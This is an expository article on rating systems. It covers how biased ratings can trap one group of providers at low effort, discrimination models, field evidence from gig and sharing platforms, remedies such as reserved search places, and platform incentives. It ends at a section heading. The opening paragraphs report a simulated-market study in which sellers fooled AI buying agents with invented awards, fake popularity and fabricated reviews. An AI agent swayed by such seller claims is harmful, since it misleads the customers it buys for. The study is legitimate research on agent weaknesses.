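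AI shopping agents could increase what sellers gain from buying fake ratings. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, an extra 0.1 of a star could roughly double the chance that GPT-4.1 would choose a product. By comparison, the Amazon sellers' weekly sales to human shoppers rose by about a quarter, and a displayed average moves more slowly than the ratings for a single week. If agents keep reacting this strongly, a seller who can raise the displayed score by a tenth of a star will earn far more from doing so, and will recover the cost of the same number of fakes sooner.

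AI agents that buy for customers may also believe claims that never passed through a rating system. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulated market, researchers let some businesses try to manipulate these agents and found weaknesses across the models they tested. The six tactics included fake credentials and fake popularity (InfoQ, 2025). Some restaurants invented a mention in the Michelin Guide or a similar honor and backed it with fabricated certificates, while others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and added made-up reviews. Buying agents that give weight to sellers' own claims would make a good reputation cheaper to fake, because an invented award costs nothing, whereas a bought review on Amazon costs the seller most of the product's price.

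## Why can one group of providers be kept at high effort and another not?

Biased ratings leave some providers with a bad record despite good work, the opposite of what happens when a provider buys ratings. Smit and Santos studied this case with a model of a platform with forty providers, twenty in a favoured group and twenty in a disadvantaged one, such as an ethnic minority. The two groups have the same costs and abilities and earn the same from each job. The platform hides which group a provider belongs to while users are choosing, but users know by the time they write a review.

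The bias affects only the review. When a provider from the disadvantaged group makes a high effort, the user reports low effort with probability ε, the rating bias, and the provider gets a Bad rating. Providers in the favoured group always get the rating they deserve. Low effort gets a Bad rating in both groups.

### The same work for fewer jobs

In the earlier example, with five of the ten places on the list reserved, users' rating sensitivity (γ) at 0.6 and 20 of the 40 providers rated Good, a Good rating brings about 6.25 times as many jobs as a Bad one. In this thin-margin market, high effort is worthwhile only if it brings at least six times as many jobs as low effort. Careful providers in the favoured group always have a Good rating, so high effort is narrowly worthwhile for them.

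Now suppose ε is 0.3. A careful provider in the disadvantaged group has a Good rating 70% of the time and a Bad one 30% of the time, and so gets 0.7 × 6.25 + 0.3 × 1, or about 4.7 times as many jobs as a careless one. That is less than six, so low effort pays better. This arithmetic is simplified in the same way as for the unbiased market, and the same correction lowers the two figures to about 6.0 and 4.5 without changing the result.

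More generally, if a Good rating brings R times as many jobs as a Bad one, high effort pays for the disadvantaged group only when

(1 − ε)R + ε > b / (b − c)

where b is the revenue from a job and c the cost of doing it properly.

| Rating bias (ε) | R needed in Smit and Santos's thin-margin market | R needed by Tadelis's seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 1.7 |
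| 0.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

Bias makes the two groups behave differently only where the reward for effort is barely enough. The favoured group needs only the figure in the top row, however strong the bias against the other group. In the thin-margin market with ε at 0.3, a platform that makes a Good rating worth seven Bad ones will keep the favoured group at high effort but not the disadvantaged one. On the same platform, both groups of sellers with the costs in Tadelis's example would work hard, because seven is far more than either needs.

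### Neither group, one group or both

Smit and Santos's simulations produce three outcomes. If the platform reserves no places and users ignore ratings, neither group works hard and the bias has no effect. With ten places, five of them reserved, γ at 0.6 and ε at 0.3, only the favoured group works hard. With all ten reserved, both groups do. As the platform reserved more places in another set of runs, with a list of twenty, γ at 0.8 and ε at 0.15, the market went through all three outcomes in that order.

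By this arithmetic, a market where nearly everyone starts at low effort might arrive at the split. Good ratings are rare and valuable at first, so both groups gain from working hard, and both improve. The reward shrinks as more providers earn Good ratings. Once about 13 providers have one, R falls below 8.1, and careful providers in the disadvantaged group earn less than their careless peers. But R stays above six until about 21 providers have a Good rating, so the favoured group keeps improving until all twenty of its members work hard. By then the disadvantaged group has returned to low effort.

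In this version of the model, providers copy only members of their own group. A careless provider in the disadvantaged group never compares earnings with a careful provider in the favoured group. The comparison would not be useful anyway, because the same effort would not bring the same jobs.

Smit and Santos's own explanation, which they offer as a guess, is that disadvantaged providers struggle to keep a Good rating and the platform doesn't promote them enough when they have one.

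Reserving all ten places solves the second problem so well that the first no longer affects effort. Once ten other providers have a Good rating, a provider with a Bad one appears on no list and gets no jobs. A careful provider in the disadvantaged group still gets a Bad rating three times in ten, but it gets some jobs, while a careless one would get none. High effort is also worthwhile before the market reaches that point, because even with the bias, the first careful provider among careless ones would get about seven times as many jobs as the others.

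The disadvantaged group still earns less when everyone works equally hard. When all forty providers work hard, about 34 have a Good rating at any time, and only 14 of those belong to the disadvantaged group. Its members each get roughly 70% as many jobs as providers in the other group.

The model updates ratings immediately, which makes any strict list look better than it would in practice, and this matters even more when ratings are biased. On a real platform that showed only well-rated providers, a single wrong rating could end a careful provider's career. With ε at 0.3, a careful provider would get 3.3 jobs on average before a wrong rating arrived and earn 0.2 on each, or about 0.67 in total. A provider who skimped on the first job would earn 1.2 before being shut out, so low effort would again be more profitable. Without a way back onto the list, high effort pays only if the bias is below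 one in six.

### A bias that leaves no trace

Once the groups have split, the ratings look fair. Users give the disadvantaged group Bad ratings, and these are accurate because nearly all its members are skimping. The bias affects only ratings of good work, which hardly anyone in the group is doing. A platform that checked its ratings against independent evidence, such as delivery tracking, would find almost no mistakes and could easily conclude that this group simply gives worse service. But if users were biased against the other group instead, the two groups would switch effort levels.

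Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published a standard economic model of this kind of trap in 1993. In it, employers believe that one group of workers has invested less in its skills, so they give that group fewer of the better jobs. Workers in the group foresee this, decide that training isn't worthwhile, and so make the belief true. Lambin and Palikot cite a 2017 study of French grocery stores by Glover, Pallais and Pariente as evidence that discrimination can be self-fulfilling.

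In Smit and Santos's model, the bias lowers effort, but low effort never makes the bias worse because ε is fixed. If users who had often had poor service from the group came to expect it, and marked down the next good job for that reason, ε would rise and the group's low effort would be harder to escape.

Removing the bias might not raise the disadvantaged group's effort either. With five reserved places, high effort stops being worthwhile at about 21 Good ratings even without bias, and the favoured group already supplies twenty. One or two disadvantaged providers could gain by improving, but then there would be too much competition for the reserved places for the rest to gain. The platform would have to reserve more places as well as correct the ratings. Otherwise the groups would swap positions only slowly, as providers randomly changed their habits.

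### When the rule itself treats groups differently

Reputations can divide groups even when users make no mistakes. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a simpler game in which one person decides whether to give something up to help another. Each player can see the other's reputation and whether they belong to the same group. Under a shared rule, the person who decided then gets a good or bad reputation, and the rule can differ for actions within a group and across groups. There are 256 such rules.

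A rule might be strict within a group and lenient across groups. Within the group, people would lose their good reputation for helping someone with a bad one or for refusing to help someone with a good one. Across groups, they would lose it only for refusing to help someone with a good reputation. Some rules led to cooperation with everyone and others to cooperation that favoured one group, even though only the rule distinguished the groups. When Smit and Santos replaced the mathematical analysis with agents that learned by trial and error, fewer rules led to fair cooperation. If cooperation brought only a small benefit, some of the agents also had to be cooperative from the start.

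The sizes of the groups matter too. If the majority refuses to cooperate, the minority can't keep up cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can keep cooperating when the minority refuses. This is probably because people in a small group deal mostly with outsiders.

Smit and Santos also describe two studies from 2023. Kessinger and colleagues let each group follow its own rule and found that cooperation can collapse when news of people's conduct stays inside their group. Stewart and Raihani found that people who judge others by their group can become too pessimistic about outsiders' willingness to cooperate.

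Everyone in these games both gives and receives help, whereas on a platform like Airbnb, hosts serve guests and guests rarely serve hosts in return. The nearest equivalent on a platform would be a rating category that one group finds harder to satisfy with the same effort. For example, if clients score freelancers on "communication" and mark down a foreign accent, good work can get a Bad rating even when every client applies the category honestly.

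### When one group's good ratings are out of date

Ratings can also divide identical groups even when neither the ratings nor the rules are biased. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) models a market in which sellers' quality changes at random over time, but a seller's rating is updated only when somebody buys. A Good rating is therefore more reliable if the seller has had many recent customers.

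Suppose a seller's quality switches between high and low about once every 20 months, and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. If well-rated sellers in one group make four sales a month, 97.6% of them are high-quality. If well-rated sellers in the other group make one sale a month, 91.7% are. Buyers who know this have good reason to prefer the busier group, which keeps it busier. Buyers eventually compete so hard for the busier sellers that the other group becomes equally attractive, but by then the difference in sales is permanent.

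Extra attention from buyers to one group's badly rated sellers doesn't last. The sellers who have improved soon earn Good ratings and leave the badly rated pool. Those who remain are worse on average, so buyers lose interest in them.

Che and colleagues find that such an unequal market can exist only when buyers and sellers find each other easily enough and the ratings are of middling quality. Very poor ratings give too little information about a seller for freshness to matter, while very good ones are accurate for both groups. Improving a poor rating system may therefore create a gap between groups before further improvement removes it. In Smit and Santos's market, by contrast, lowering the bias can only strengthen the disadvantaged group's reason to work hard.

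Equal treatment is also possible in Che and colleagues' market, but it is often unstable, so a slight shift of buyers towards one group sets off a larger shift. Whenever unequal outcomes exist, at least one of them is stable.

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, calls this a "learning trap" because buyers learn little about the group they avoid. It compares the model with one by Komiyama and Noda, in which employers permanently underestimate a group. These employers hire whoever looks best at the moment and never collect the evidence that would correct them, which makes the outcome inefficient as well as unfair.

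In Che and colleagues' model, sellers don't choose their quality, so low effort plays no part in the result. But Che and colleagues point out that the gain from having high rather than low quality is larger in the favoured group. If sellers could choose their quality, those in the neglected group would have less reason to invest in it, and Coate and Loury's trap would add to this one.

### When users expect too little of newcomers

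In Monachou and Ashlagi's model (*Discrimination in Online Markets*, 2019), minority and majority workers are equally likely to be skilled, but biased employers start out believing that minority workers are less likely to be. All employers interpret reviews the same way and combine them with their initial beliefs.

Suppose that 60% of workers in each group are skilled, that biased employers think the figure for minority workers is 30%, and that employers give their initial belief as much weight as ten reviews. A minority worker's record then changes their opinions as follows:

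| Reviews, all good | Unbiased employer's estimate | Biased employer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | 80% | 65% |
| 90 | 96% | 93% |

The gap closes with experience, but minority workers still earn less over their careers because they never make up for the work they lose at the start. They also collect reviews more slowly, since biased employers turn them down more often, and some may never catch up. Monachou and Ashlagi show that if no employer is willing to hire a worker who looks very weak, some bad early reviews can end hiring altogether, and employers then stop learning about the worker's skill. Skill in this model is fixed at birth, so a minority worker who gets no jobs may still be excellent.

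Lambin and Palikot account for how providers respond, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about effort from Smit and Santos. Lambin and Palikot study the carpooling service BlaBlaCar, where passengers see a driver's name and photograph before booking. From passengers' choices, they estimate that passengers expect service of 3.06 on a five-point scale from a new minority driver and 4.71 from a new majority driver. The grades passengers give for early rides average 4.92 for minority drivers and 4.94 for majority drivers.

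New minority drivers respond by investing more in their reputations. The researchers estimate that they make 22% more effort than other newcomers and set prices 7.2% below the level that would maximize immediate profit, compared with 4.7% for the others. Most of the extra effort fades within the first few reviews. The revenue gap is 11.6% among drivers with up to five reviews and 3.3% among those with more than fifteen.

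In one of Lambin and Palikot's simulations, giving passengers correct expectations raises new minority drivers' effort by a further 4.6%, which suggests that prejudice reduces their effort. Passengers who expect little book less often, and a driver with fewer bookings has less to gain from a good reputation. Minority drivers' extra effort seems to come mainly from the wider spread of quality among them. Passengers are less certain about each driver, so a first review has a weight of 12.7% in their opinion, against 9.1% for a majority driver. Drivers respond to low expectations mainly by lowering their prices. With correct expectations, minority newcomers' discount shrinks from 7.2% to 5.7%.

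Lambin and Palikot's simulation comes closer to modelling biased ratings. It assumes that passengers never fully credit minority drivers' good rides, so even a long record leaves passengers' opinion of them too low. New minority drivers' effort then falls by 5.4%. Effort also falls in Smit and Santos's model, but there a whole group stops making an effort. Much of the difference comes from the choices available in each model. Lambin and Palikot's drivers can work slightly less hard, whereas Smit and Santos's providers must either do the job properly or skimp. Because those providers copy whichever choice earns more, a small loss of reward near the threshold can change the conduct of all of them. People can clean a flat or drive politely to varying degrees, which suggests that effort in real groups would diverge more gradually than in Smit and Santos's model.

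*Does reputation hinder entry?*, an early draft by Lambin and Palikot (2017), describes a harsher possibility. In its model, a client decides whether to keep the current driver or try a new one. If two drivers are equally able but one comes from a group that clients think less able on average, that driver would have to work harder once hired and would leave the client better off. But a client with no record to consult picks from the group they think is better on average, so the other driver is never hired. Lambin and Palikot called this a "reputation trap". Good records release drivers from it, although a client who remembers too well may stay with a familiar driver and keep newcomers out.

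### Telling the explanations apart

The models make different predictions about the disadvantaged group's conduct and about what further reviews will do for it.

| Model | Source of the gap | Disadvantaged group's effort | Effect of more reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and Santos | Users mark down good work | Low, if the reward for a Good rating is middling | None, while the bias lasts |
| Che and colleagues | Good ratings go stale | Not a choice | Can open a gap, and later close it |
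| Monachou and Ashlagi | Some employers expect less skill | Not a choice | Gap in hiring shrinks, but lost pay stays lost |
| Lambin and Palikot | Passengers expect worse rides | Higher at first, then about equal | Gap in revenue nearly closes |

A researcher could test these predictions with a measure of service that doesn't depend on users' opinions. If disadvantaged providers gave worse service at every stage of their careers, that would fit Smit and Santos, but it would also fit a real difference in ability. To tell these apart, the researcher would have to make the ratings fairer and the reward for good ratings large enough to motivate effort, then see whether service improved. If disadvantaged providers gave better service as newcomers and equal service later, that would fit Lambin and Palikot. If their service was just as good throughout but the same rating brought them fewer jobs,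 the researcher could compare hiring among experienced providers. Monachou and Ashlagi expect the hiring gap to fade for providers with long records, while Che and colleagues expect it to last among well-rated sellers for as long as buyers favour the other group.

The BlaBlaCar data can't show whether passengers mark down minority drivers' good rides, because Lambin and Palikot measure drivers' underlying quality by the grades they receive after their first twenty reviews. Such bias would appear in the estimates as lower quality. The measured difference is only 0.108 of a grade, so any bias is probably small on BlaBlaCar, unless minority drivers are actually better.

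Smit and Santos's split is also unlikely on BlaBlaCar. The platform lists rides by departure time, so it reserves no places for drivers with good ratings. Most drivers are making the journey anyway and want to share the cost, so being courteous and punctual barely reduces their earnings. The split is more likely where providers have thin margins and the platform uses their scores to decide who appears in a search.

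## How biased are ratings in practice, and what can a platform do about it?

TaskRabbit and Fiverr come closer to those conditions than BlaBlaCar, because people sell their labour there and customers find them through search. TaskRabbit workers do household jobs such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr workers sell online services such as logo design. For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák, Wagner and colleagues collected the profiles of all 3,707 TaskRabbit workers and of 9,788 Fiverr workers in late 2015. Two people labelled each worker's race and gender from the profile photo, so the labels approximate what a customer would perceive.

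### Gaps in ratings

On TaskRabbit, where customers gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, White workers averaged 98% positive ratings and Black workers 97%. This small gap remained statistically significant after Hannák and colleagues controlled for experience and recent activity. On Fiverr, which used five stars, the median White worker had a rating of 4.8 and the median Black worker 4.6. Black workers there also had 38% fewer reviews than otherwise similar White workers.

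These gaps do not prove bias, because Hannák and colleagues could not observe the quality of the work. Even if bias explained the whole TaskRabbit gap, customers would be marking down about 1% of good jobs by Black workers, far below the rating bias (ε) of 15% to 50% that Smit and Santos simulate. With ε at 1%, the reward that keeps the favoured group at high effort would almost always be enough for the other group too.

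A cutoff can turn a tiny bias in ratings into a large one. TaskRabbit gave "Elite" status to very active workers with 98% positive reviews. If two workers are equally careful but one gets a thumbs up on 98% of jobs and the other on 97%, then after 50 ratings the first has a 74% chance of meeting the standard and the second 56%, so the second qualifies about a quarter less often. If customers or the search ranking respond mainly to Elite status, a 1% bias in single ratings has the effect of a bias of about 25%.

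TaskRabbit's search rankings also differed by race and gender. On a page of 15 results, white men appeared in position 6.5 on average and Black men in position 7.4, according to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*. White women also ranked lower than white men, while Asian workers ranked higher, and the pattern varied by city. Hannák and colleagues think customers' biases probably affected the rankings through ratings, reviews or clicks. They found no link between race and rank on Fiverr.

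### Replacing stars with a thumb

Another home-services platform, in the United States and Canada, gave researchers a cleaner test when it switched from five stars to a thumbs up or down without warning customers. Botelho, Jun and colleagues analysed 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings in a 2025 *Nature* paper, which Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* summarises. Under the five-star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72, and white workers were about 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to get a perfect rating.

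The platform used ratings to calculate pay, so non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the platform stopped using five-star ratings, the researchers no longer found a gap in ratings or income. One line of Rice Business's summary limits this result to new workers, which would make sense if established workers' scores still included old five-star ratings.

About 85% of customers gave five stars. If any lower rating counted as Bad, the rating gap would correspond to an ε of roughly 0.045. In Smit and Santos's thin-margin market, a Good rating would then have to bring 6.2 times as many jobs as a Bad one to keep the disadvantaged group working at high effort, compared with 6.0 times for the favoured group. The workers lost 9% of their income mainly because of how the platform turned ratings into pay.

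*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports online experiments that help explain why the thumbs scale worked. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale. The effect was weaker when participants used the thumbs scale, or when they used five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. What raters are asked may therefore matter more than how many answers they can choose from. The study covered only men, and its researchers call for replication.

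A yes-or-no rating also conveys less information than a five-star rating. BlaBlaCar switched from yes-or-no ratings to five stars in February 2014 and reworded the five categories in 2016. Lambin and Palikot tested how well a single rating of an experienced driver predicted the tone of the next ten written reviews. It explained 0.5% of the variation under the yes-or-no system, 2.1% under the first five-star system and 3.7% after the rewording. In their model, noisier ratings widen the gap in expected lifetime profit between new minority drivers and other new drivers from €33 to €39, while less noisy ratings narrow it to €26.

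A platform that calculates pay directly from ratings probably gains more from removing bias with a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale than it loses in detail. But where users start with strong prejudices and need evidence to overcome them, losing detail could hurt the people the change was meant to help. TaskRabbit's figures also show that a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale does not guarantee equal ratings.

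### Gaps in prices and acceptance

Providers with the same ratings can still be at a disadvantage. Jaeger and Sleegers (2023), in *Racial disparities in the sharing economy*, compared 96,150 Airbnb listings in 24 cities across 14 countries and found that non-white hosts charged 2.5% to 3% less than white hosts for similar homes. Among 12,648 listings in American cities, Black hosts charged 5% to 7% less and Asian hosts 4% to 6% less.

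Their 2020 draft, *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, used a face-recognition program to classify hosts by race. Its worldwide comparison controlled for review scores, number of reviews, type of home and number of bedrooms. The gap was 4.0% where guests shared the home with the host and 2.7% where they did not, as one would expect if some guests avoided contact with non-white hosts. It ranged from 9.5% in New York to nothing or a slight reversal in four cities. The listed controls for the worldwide comparison do not include neighbourhood, so location may explain part of the gap.

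Selling identical goods gives stronger evidence of what causes such gaps. Smit and Santos cite a study by Ayres, Banaji and Jolls in which baseball cards on eBay sold for 20% less on average when the photo showed a Black hand holding the card instead of a white one.

A lower price directly weakens the incentive to do good work. If a provider in the thin-margin market has to charge 5% less, revenue per job falls from 1.2 to 1.14 while careful work still costs 1. High effort then has to bring 8.1 times as many jobs as low effort, up from six times. This weakens the incentive as much as a rating bias of 0.3 does, and fairer ratings would not remove the effect. For Tadelis's seller, the required ratio rises only from 1.5 to 1.54.

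*Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) reports a field experiment in which Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. The gap was largest among hosts who had never had an African-American guest. The experiment shows prejudice on the platform, but it did not test whether guests rate Black hosts unfairly.

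### How biased ratings can still reduce discrimination

Several studies find that reviews help groups that face discrimination. Lambin and Palikot describe a field experiment by Cui, Li and Zhang in which Airbnb hosts were 19 percentage points less likely to accept guests with African-American-sounding names. A single positive review made that gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. Abrahao and colleagues reported in 2017 that reputation offsets the effect of social biases on trust among Airbnb users.

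French railway workers struck on two days in every five from April to June 2018, and travellers turned to the carpooling platform BlaBlaCar. Drivers who happened to travel on strike days filled about 50% more seats, and so collected reviews faster. Lambin and Palikot compared how earnings changed after the strike for drivers who had and had not driven on a strike day. Among drivers with up to 15 reviews, driving on a strike day raised later revenue by €2.86 a trip for minority drivers and €1.78 for others. Experienced drivers gained nothing measurable. The difference between minority and other newcomers is only marginally significant. The estimates include every effect of driving on a strike day, though extra reviews are the most likely lasting one.

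Zeng (2024) analysed all American Airbnb listings from May 2015 to April 2023 and found that Black, Hispanic and Asian hosts faced lower demand than white hosts with similar homes and were more likely to leave the platform. Good numerical ratings did not improve their position relative to white hosts. This may be because so many Airbnb hosts have near-perfect scores that guests learn little from a high one.

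Biased ratings can still reduce discrimination if users would be more biased without them. BlaBlaCar passengers expected new minority drivers to be 1.65 grades worse than other newcomers. One review changes passengers' opinions only a little, but a long record would correct most of that error. This would hold even if every review undervalued the driver by 0.07 of a grade, the size of the gap on the home-services platform. Once a driver has a long record, any bias in the ratings would account for a larger share of the remaining gap.

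Reviews also help only people who get them. Kas, Corten and van de Rijt (2022), in *The role of reputation systems in digital discrimination*, argue that minorities benefit more from each rating but have a harder time collecting them, so the two effects may cancel out. Comparing rated users with unrated ones measures the benefit but not the difficulty of getting rated. On BlaBlaCar, minority newcomers sold 9.6% fewer seats than comparable drivers, so they had fewer chances to earn a review.

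None of these field studies directly measured how hard providers in each group worked. Lambin and Palikot come closest, but they infer effort from how far drivers' early grades exceed their later ones, and passengers' biases could distort those grades. Nobody has yet shown that biased ratings pushed a real group of providers into low effort. A platform could test this by strengthening the reward for good ratings in some randomly chosen cities and comparing late arrivals and cancellations by group. eBay's ranking experiment showed that such trials are feasible, but this trial would have to last long enough for providers to notice the change.

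### What happens when the platform ignores group

Smit and Santos compare remedies on two measures. User experience is the long-run average share of providers on high effort, which they treat as a user's chance of getting good service. The earnings ratio is the average earnings of the worse-off group divided by those of the better-off group, so 1 means equality.

Suppose the platform is allowed to favour well-rated providers but not to consider their group. With a list of twenty, a rating sensitivity (γ) of 0.8 and ε at 0.15, user experience keeps improving as the platform reserves more places for providers with Good ratings, even after both groups have started working hard, until all twenty places are reserved. The earnings ratio peaks earlier and then falls, because a stricter list more often leaves out careful providers with undeserved Bad ratings. Beyond that peak, the platform can improve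 service only by widening the earnings gap.

The previous section's arithmetic indicates how much is at stake in that choice. If everyone works equally hard and a Good rating brings R times as many jobs as a Bad one, the earnings ratio is 1 − ε + ε/R. Lowering R narrows the gap, but R has to stay high enough to keep the disadvantaged group at high effort. In the thin-margin market this gives:

| Rating bias (ε) | Earnings ratio if R is just high enough for both groups to work hard | Earnings ratio if the list shows only Good ratings |
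|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 87% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |

By this estimate, changing how strict the list is recovers only two to five points. Most of the gap comes from the bias itself, and a platform that ignores group membership cannot remove it by changing the strictness.

### Reserving places for the disadvantaged group

Smit and Santos then let the platform guarantee members of the disadvantaged group k_M of the places reserved for providers rated Good. When the list has twenty places and γ is 0.8, the earnings ratio is highest with three guaranteed places if ε is 0.15, and with nine if ε is 0.5. User experience barely changes, because users see as many well-rated providers as before.

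The figure of three can be reproduced by assuming that everyone works hard and all twenty places go to providers rated Good. At any time, 17 of the 20 disadvantaged providers and all 20 favoured ones have a Good rating. If the platform fills the twenty places at random from these 37, the disadvantaged group gets 9.2 places on average and the favoured group 10.8. If it first fills three places from the disadvantaged group, that group's 14 remaining Good-rated providers compete with the 20 favoured ones for the other 17 places. On average, the disadvantaged group gets seven of these and the favoured group ten, so each group ends up with ten places in total. In this setting, the right number of reserved places equals the number of careful providers with undeserved Bad ratings. With ε at 0.5 that would be ten, close to the nine in the simulation.

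This equalises the two groups but not the individuals in them. The three disadvantaged providers with wrong ratings still get no jobs, and on a real platform the same three might keep getting none.

Reserving too many places can be worse than reserving none. If a platform expects ε to be 0.5 and reserves nine of twenty places, but ε is actually 0.15, the disadvantaged group gets about twelve places. The favoured group then earns 65% as much as the disadvantaged group. Without reserved places, the disadvantaged group would have earned 85% as much as the favoured group. If ε is about 0.045, as the five-star ratings on the home-services platform suggest, reserving one place in twenty is enough, though a cutoff like TaskRabbit's could justify more.

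Smit and Santos tested what happens when the platform knows only a range for the bias, ε. With a true value of 0.35, reserving places still beat ignoring group, both on average and in the worst case, when the range ran from about 0.09 to 0.61 and even when it was wider. Choosing for the average or for the worst case gave nearly the same results until the range became very wide. But they centred each range on the true value, and a platform that consistently overestimates the bias would get less reassuring results.

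### Objections to reserved places

Very large reservations can weaken the favoured group's incentive. Suppose a platform reserves fifteen of its twenty places for Good-rated providers from the disadvantaged group. Favoured providers then appear only in the five open places, where a Good rating does not improve their chance of being listed. With γ at 0.8, users who see them are five times as likely to pick a Good provider as a Bad one. High effort requires a ratio of six in the thin-margin market, so low effort is more profitable there. In the simulations, service suffered in this way only when ε was low and k_M very high.

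The legal obstacles are greater if the groups are racial. American law bars racial discrimination in private contracts, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, from running a grant contest open only to Black women because the contest probably broke that law. A platform that reserved places in its search results for one race would invite a similar challenge. Ignoring the problem also carries legal risk. Smit and Santos mention a lawsuit alleging that Uber violated civil rights law by removing drivers with low ratings.

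The platform also has to know which group each provider belongs to. Smit and Santos assume it can work this out from the identification providers submit, but identity documents often do not state race. Researchers have had trouble inferring it. Hannák and colleagues could not label the race and gender of 12% of TaskRabbit workers and 56% of Fiverr workers, and the program that Jaeger and Sleegers used failed on 35% of listings. Asking providers would be more accurate, but some might lie to gain a reserved place.

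In the model, users cannot see a provider's group when they choose. Airbnb and BlaBlaCar show names and photos, which can reveal it, so users may see a provider in a reserved place and still not choose them. Smit and Santos cite work on online hiring by Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, who found that fairer rankings help but employers' gender biases can reduce the benefit.

Favoured providers may also resent the policy. They lose about 7% of their places on the list when ε is 0.15, and a quarter when ε is 0.5. They may not believe the ratings were biased, because their own ratings were accurate. Smit and Santos do not model collective action by providers, so their results do not show whether such a policy would survive protests or an organised departure from the platform.

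### Correcting the ratings instead

A platform can also adjust the scores themselves. Goel, Rutagarama and Faltings (2020), as summarised by Smit and Santos, proposed making the smallest changes to everyone's average ratings that bring the correlation between score and group below a chosen limit. The platform has to decide how much remaining bias to allow and how much information to give up, and the method offers no obvious way to make either choice.

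Correcting for bias works best when scores are detailed. If a platform has good evidence that users underrate one group by 0.07 stars, it can add 0.07 to each member's average. Members who do better work still get higher scores than others in the group, which preserves the incentive to make an effort. But a rating gap between groups may partly reflect real differences in service. If biased ratings have already led a group to put in less effort, its low scores are mostly accurate, and raising them would reward low effort.

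If ratings are only Good or Bad, fully correcting for bias can remove the disadvantaged group's incentive to work hard. To give both groups the same share of Good ratings when everyone works hard, the platform would have to upgrade every Bad rating in the disadvantaged group, since it can't tell which ones are wrong. A provider from that group who skimped would then still have a Good rating and get as many jobs as a careful one. Reserved places avoid this problem because providers have to earn a Good rating to get a place.

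## Does the platform itself want accurate ratings?

The platform decides whether to reserve places, correct scores and delete fake reviews. Most platforms earn a commission on each sale, whether the seller does good work or cheats. If a low rating leads a buyer not to buy at all, the platform earns nothing. But if ratings become worthless, buyers stop trusting anyone on the site, and the platform loses all its commission.

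Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin worked out how far a commission-earning platform would distort its ratings, using the model in which honest sellers and cheats settle into a stable mix. The platform can change t, the chance that an honest seller gets the Good label, and f, the chance that a cheat does. In money terms, suppose every sale costs $100 and an honest sale leaves the buyer and seller each $85 better off, before the seller pays the commission (r = 0.85).

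### How many cheats can pass as good

Honest selling survives only if t(r − m) exceeds f(1 − m), where m is the commission, so f has to stay below

t(r − m) / (1 − m)

With a commission of $72, an honest seller keeps $13 and a cheat keeps $28. Even if every honest seller has the Good label, the platform can give it to no more than 13/28 of the cheats, or about 46%. Above that level, cheats earn more than honest sellers and become more common until buyers refuse to buy from anyone, so the platform's income falls to zero.

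| Commission on a $100 sale | Cap on f if an honest seller gains $85 | Cap on f if an honest seller gains $67 (Tadelis's seller) |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 82% | 61% |
| $30 | 79% | 52% |
| $45 | 73% | 39% |
| $72 | 46% | No honest seller can stay |

Many platforms charge commissions closer to the one in the top row than the one in the bottom row. At 15%, a platform could label four in five cheats as Good before honest sellers gave up, provided it never mislabelled an honest seller. The threat of collapse therefore only loosely limits a platform with a modest commission.

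### When accuracy costs nothing

If the platform can choose any t and f for free, it does best by giving every honest seller the Good label. A Bad label then proves that a seller is a cheat, so nobody buys from one. Cheats make fewer sales than honest sellers, earn less and die out. Every visitor buys, and the platform collects its full commission each time.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin show that the platform then does equally well at any value of f below the cap. By their formula for the stable mix, no cheats are left to mislabel, so f affects no one. Buyers and honest sellers do as well as they can at that commission, and only cheats lose. The platform's interest matches its users' only because recognising every honest seller is free in this case, which it never is in practice.

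### When accuracy costs money

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin then suppose that a simple rating system gives the Good label to 60% of honest sellers and 40% of cheats at no cost. Improving on this costs more the more accurate the system becomes, and perfect accuracy is impossible. In their simulations, the most profitable system usually gave the label to more than 60% of honest sellers, but also to more than 40% of cheats.

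Applying their formulas to three systems shows why. The commission is $45, and the cost of accuracy follows one of the settings they use.

| Honest sellers and cheats labelled Good | Cost per visitor | Platform's profit per visitor | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (free) | $0 | $34 | $18 |
| 80% and 40% | $7 | $31 | $44 |
| 80% and 50% | $3 | $36 | $38 |

The platform chooses the third system. Buyers are better off than with the free system, but they would gain another $6 per visit if the platform were stricter with cheats. Cheats gain from the leniency, and honest sellers make up a smaller share of the market.

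Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin describe this as a platform paying to make good and bad sellers harder to tell apart. The figures suggest a less sinister explanation, that the platform is mainly cutting costs. Moving from the second system to the third raises its commission income by only 27 cents per visitor and saves about $4 in running costs. The platform still spends money to recognise honest sellers, but it spends less to catch cheats.

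Even the 27 cents depends on a debatable assumption. In the stable mix, buying from a seller labelled Bad gains a buyer nothing on average, so Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin assume that buyers accept such sellers half the time. But at that rate, cheats in the second system earn $38.50 per visitor and honest sellers earn $36, so the mix would not be stable. The two earn the same only if buyers accept a Bad label 40% of the time in the second system and 23% in the third. At those rates, passing more cheats makes buyers warier, so sales fall and commission income drops by $1.77 per visitor instead of rising. The third system still makes more profit than the second, because the platform saves more on policing than it loses in commission. The cost of policing is therefore a stronger reason to expect lax ratings than extra commission from cheats.

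### When the platform sets its own commission

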